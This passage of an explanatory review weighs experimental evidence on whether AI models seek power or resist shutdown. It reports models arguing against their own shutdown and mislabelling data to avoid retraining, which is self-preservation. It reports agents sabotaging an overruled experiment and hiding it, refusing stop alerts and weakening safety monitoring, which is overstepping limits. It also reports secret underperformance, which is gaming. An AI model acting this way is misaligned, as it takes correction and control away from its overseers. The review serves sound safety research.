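| 30B, trained for longer reasoning | 73% | 4% |

Training the models to follow instructions made their power-seeking easier to influence in both directions, so a developer can suppress it with a sentence and someone else can bring it out the same way. With the second ending, the larger trained models also did slightly better than the smaller ones, though Hoscilowicz warns against drawing conclusions from differences of a few points. The experiment had no neutral ending, so it can't show what the models would do by default. It also measured only what they wrote, and none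 of their proposals could be carried out.

*SchemeArena* (2026) found that giving models an explicit long-term goal made them scheme much more than pressure did. With such a goal, scheming rates ranged from 74% for OpenAI's o1 to 81% for Qwen3-8B. But the goal in its example was to establish lasting access and make others dependent on the model so that its deployment would continue, so a model that tried to entrench itself was following instructions. To test convergence, researchers would have to assign a goal such as improving bus timetables and see whether the model entrenched itself anyway.

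Fine-tuning can also strengthen the tendency. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on answers in which an AI argued against its own shutdown because it would lose accumulated context and leave work unfinished. The effect carried over to 36 new scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar events, and was strongest when the training answers gave the most explicit first-person reasons for continuing. Anthropic similarly found that examples with reasons worked best for teaching restraint.

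There is no consistent sign that more training or larger models make the tendency worse. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Perez and colleagues found that larger models expressed a stronger preference for keeping their goals, and that more training on human feedback strengthened a stated preference for avoiding shutdown. But Alparslan and colleagues saw such reasoning become rarer over most of a model's reinforcement learning on math and code, so the content of the training seems to matter more than the amount.

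Most of these tests can't distinguish a model's bias toward itself from its opinion about the case. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this by asking a model whether a company should replace its current AI with a better one. The model answers once as the current AI, once as the proposed replacement and once as a neutral judge, with the same performance figures each time. If it recommended replacement 90% of the time as the neutral judge but only 40% of the time as the current AI, the 50-point gap would have to come from the role. This design doesn't show whether the model cares about its survival or is playing a character who does.

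### Ordinary work on a server

Blackmail scenarios are unusual, so a forecaster also needs to know what models do in routine work. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had seven models administer a Linux computer. Each run consisted of ten tasks, such as configuring a service or creating a user account. The tasks did not require extra power, but seeking it might seem to help. The researchers looked for actions that went beyond the task, including keeping unneeded access, hoarding resources and concealing activity.

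An AI judge flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of those flags, or 1.4% of all tasks. Corrected for the judge's errors, the estimated rates ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's rate was high partly because the model repeatedly started the next task before anyone had assigned it, which looks more like misreading instructions than seeking power.

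To check that the judge could detect power-seeking, the researchers explicitly told a model to seek power, and the judge flagged every run. This shows that the judge can catch blatant cases, but it could have missed subtler ones, because people reviewed only a sample of the tasks it had cleared.

In half of the runs, the prompt included a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. The threat did not increase the number of tasks the judge flagged, although it should have if models seek power when their survival is at stake. The judge flagged 14 of 700 tasks with no threat or warning about oversight, and 7 of 700 with the threat alone. When the prompt included a warning that people would review the model's work for shortcuts, the judge flagged 15 of 700 both with and without the threat. With so few flagged tasks, these differences could easily be due to chance.

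The behavior of Claude Opus 4.6 suggests why the threat had so little effect. When its pass rate fell below 70%, it often went back to repair tasks it had failed earlier, and wrote openly that it was doing so to avoid termination. The easiest way to do that was to do its job better. Gaining power wasn't useful for survival here, so the result is weak evidence of what models would do if doing their job couldn't save them.

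The rate was 8.7% for tasks that took 16 to 20 steps and 1.0% for those that took five or fewer. This could mean that models seek more access when they are stuck, as the thesis predicts. But only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 showed a clear link between the number of steps and the rate, and Azarm and colleagues think Gemini's confusion may explain the link in its case.

A more troubling result came from a security alert that the researchers sent during the runs. It told the model to abandon its work and included a code that the original instructions had mentioned. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 rejected between 60% and 70% of the alerts. Both questioned whether the alerts were genuine. The researchers didn't count this as power-seeking, which seems right, since a careful administrator should be suspicious of strange messages. But a system that refuses a genuine order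 to stop creates the same problem for its operator whether it wants power or doubts who sent the order.

### Influence for moral reasons

Newer models have interfered with people's decisions for reasons that have little to do with survival. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, put models from several companies into simulated jobs. In one, a model on an AI research project had objected to an experiment that might remove another model's ability to withdraw its consent, and the project's leaders had overruled the objection. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. Most other models interfered at least sometimes, but almost always told the team.

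These rates come from scenarios that the researchers adjusted until they found failures, so the rates aren't estimates of how often such failures happen in practice. Twelve of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 20 runs also included a remark that the model might be in a test.

Another of their experiments is among the best tests of whether models respond to how useful influence would be. The researchers asked AI judges to label conversations in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds. The correct label was always "noncompliant", and only the stated use of the labels changed. When the prompt said that developers would use conversations labeled "noncompliant" to train such behavior out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86% of the time. It was wrong 17% of the time when the other label would have that effect, and 28% of the time when the prompt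 stated no consequence. Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74% to 3% when the consequence was moved from "noncompliant" to the other label.

The models were evidently choosing labels partly for their effects. Confusion about the definition can explain some of the errors, since a stricter definition removed most of them, but it can't explain why the errors depended so much on the label's consequence. Obedience can't fully explain the errors either. When the researchers let the judges decline to answer, most of the Claude models' wrong labels disappeared, but Sonnet 4.6 still gave one 27% of the time.

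This resembles keeping one's goals unchanged, an item on Bostrom's list. In some of their reasoning, the models described the label as affecting future versions of themselves. But they were protecting a particular value, their refusal to assist with harm, and using a small amount of influence that someone had given them. Models from other companies did this far less, with GPT-5.5 at 11% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1%. Lynch and colleagues had chosen subjects that Claude models care about, so the gap doesn't show that the other models are more reliable. It suggests that predicting when a model will use influence requires knowing what it values.

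### What developers report

The companies' own assessments of the models they released in 2026 are mixed. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported "no new concerning alignment properties" compared with a model whose alignment risk the company considered very low. By September, when it released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic had raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents.

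OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when it faces a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time when OpenAI removed its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This behavior could do real damage, and the improvement again suggests that developers can reduce a tendency once they know about it.

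In Astra's system card, OpenAI acknowledges that a model's awareness of being tested limits what the results can show, and that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. According to Transformer, an AI policy publication, OpenAI also writes in the card that if the model secretly underperformed on purpose, the company "would likely be unable to catch it".

Some evidence comes from real use. Fortune reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. ABC News described two more recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. OpenAI said this behavior could be benign over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

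Over-persistence would be consistent with the results of the shutdown quiz, where models prioritized finishing the task over a safety measure. These cases show that such behavior happens outside experiments, but not how often, because a list of incidents leaves out the tasks that went well.

### Lessons from the study of apes

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Such anecdotes excited researchers until the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed. He found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see.

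Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute see similar faults in tests of AI. They argue that researchers rely too much on striking anecdotes, often lack control conditions, don't say clearly what would count as scheming, and attribute wishes and intentions to models without enough evidence. In the blackmail study, for example, the scenario put strong pressure on the model and ruled out other ways of reaching its goal. If the model was playing a role, its behavior in that scenario doesn't show that it's likely to behave the same way outside it.

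They also propose a test with a less sinister scenario, in which someone tells a model to recommend one dessert but also says that another is better. Nobody would be alarmed if the model wavered between the two, but a model that wavers between finishing its math and shutting down may be doing the same thing.

This criticism applies well to the original quiz, and the DeepMind researchers' follow-up supplied the kind of control that Summerfield and colleagues wanted. It applies less well to the experiment with labels, which kept the task fixed and changed only the consequence. The dessert comparison also leaves out the potential for harm. A system that wavers about shutdown may keep running when people need it to stop, even if the cause isn't sinister. The cause still matters for predicting what the system will do next.

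Summerfield and colleagues anticipate the objection that catastrophic risks justify acting on weak evidence. They reply that the seriousness of a danger shouldn't change how anyone judges the evidence for it. This is correct, though a developer can reasonably take precautions against something that is only 5% likely. Summerfield and colleagues accept that AI systems, unlike apes, improve quickly, and that researchers sometimes have to publish before running every control. They also address the objection that a model able to scheme is dangerous even if it has no inclination to. They reply that people can at least tell an obedient model what to do.

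A later review by Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025. Three reviewers separately judged whether each study measured what it was meant to measure, whether it covered all of it, and whether its results would carry over to real use. They rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", a grade for the quality of the evidence, not the probability that models have the tendency. None of the 19 studies did well on carrying over to real use. The reviewers had also chosen studies partly for their influence, which favors striking results.

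### What low rates leave open

The prediction about usefulness has better support than the prediction that different models will behave alike. Models resisted shutdown when it would interrupt their task and complied when the task was finished, and several changed their labels when the labels had consequences. One exception is that the blackmail continued even when the successor had the same goals. Behavior overlaps across models, but the rates vary enormously with the model, the wording of the prompt and the training. If every capable model had a strong drive for power regardless of its instructions, we would expect much higher rates in the server tests.

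None of these experiments gave a model a believable chance of seizing power and keeping it. A system that weighs its chance of success against the value of cooperating could therefore behave well in every test and still take power once success was likely.

A hypothetical example shows how little such tests may reveal. Suppose a forecaster considers three kinds of system equally likely. The first never seeks power, the second seeks it in 1% of ordinary tests, and the third seeks it only when it is almost sure to succeed. 1,000 tests without an incident practically rule out the second kind, which had less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of passing them all. The first and third were both certain to pass, so each now has a probability of about 50%, and another million tests of the same sort wouldn't change that.

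The forecaster would need evidence other than the low rate to consider the third kind unlikely, such as knowledge of how training shaped the system. Uuk and colleagues point out that a fully realistic test of the most dangerous behavior may be impossible to run responsibly, since it would have to give the system a real opportunity to carry it out.

Researchers could still vary the apparent chance of success within a simulation, for example by leading a model to believe that an attempt to keep control of a company's computers would work 1%, 50% or 99% of the time, while keeping its task the same. An increase in attempts as the odds improved would be a clear warning. If the model never tried, the result would be reassuring only to the extent that it had believed the odds.
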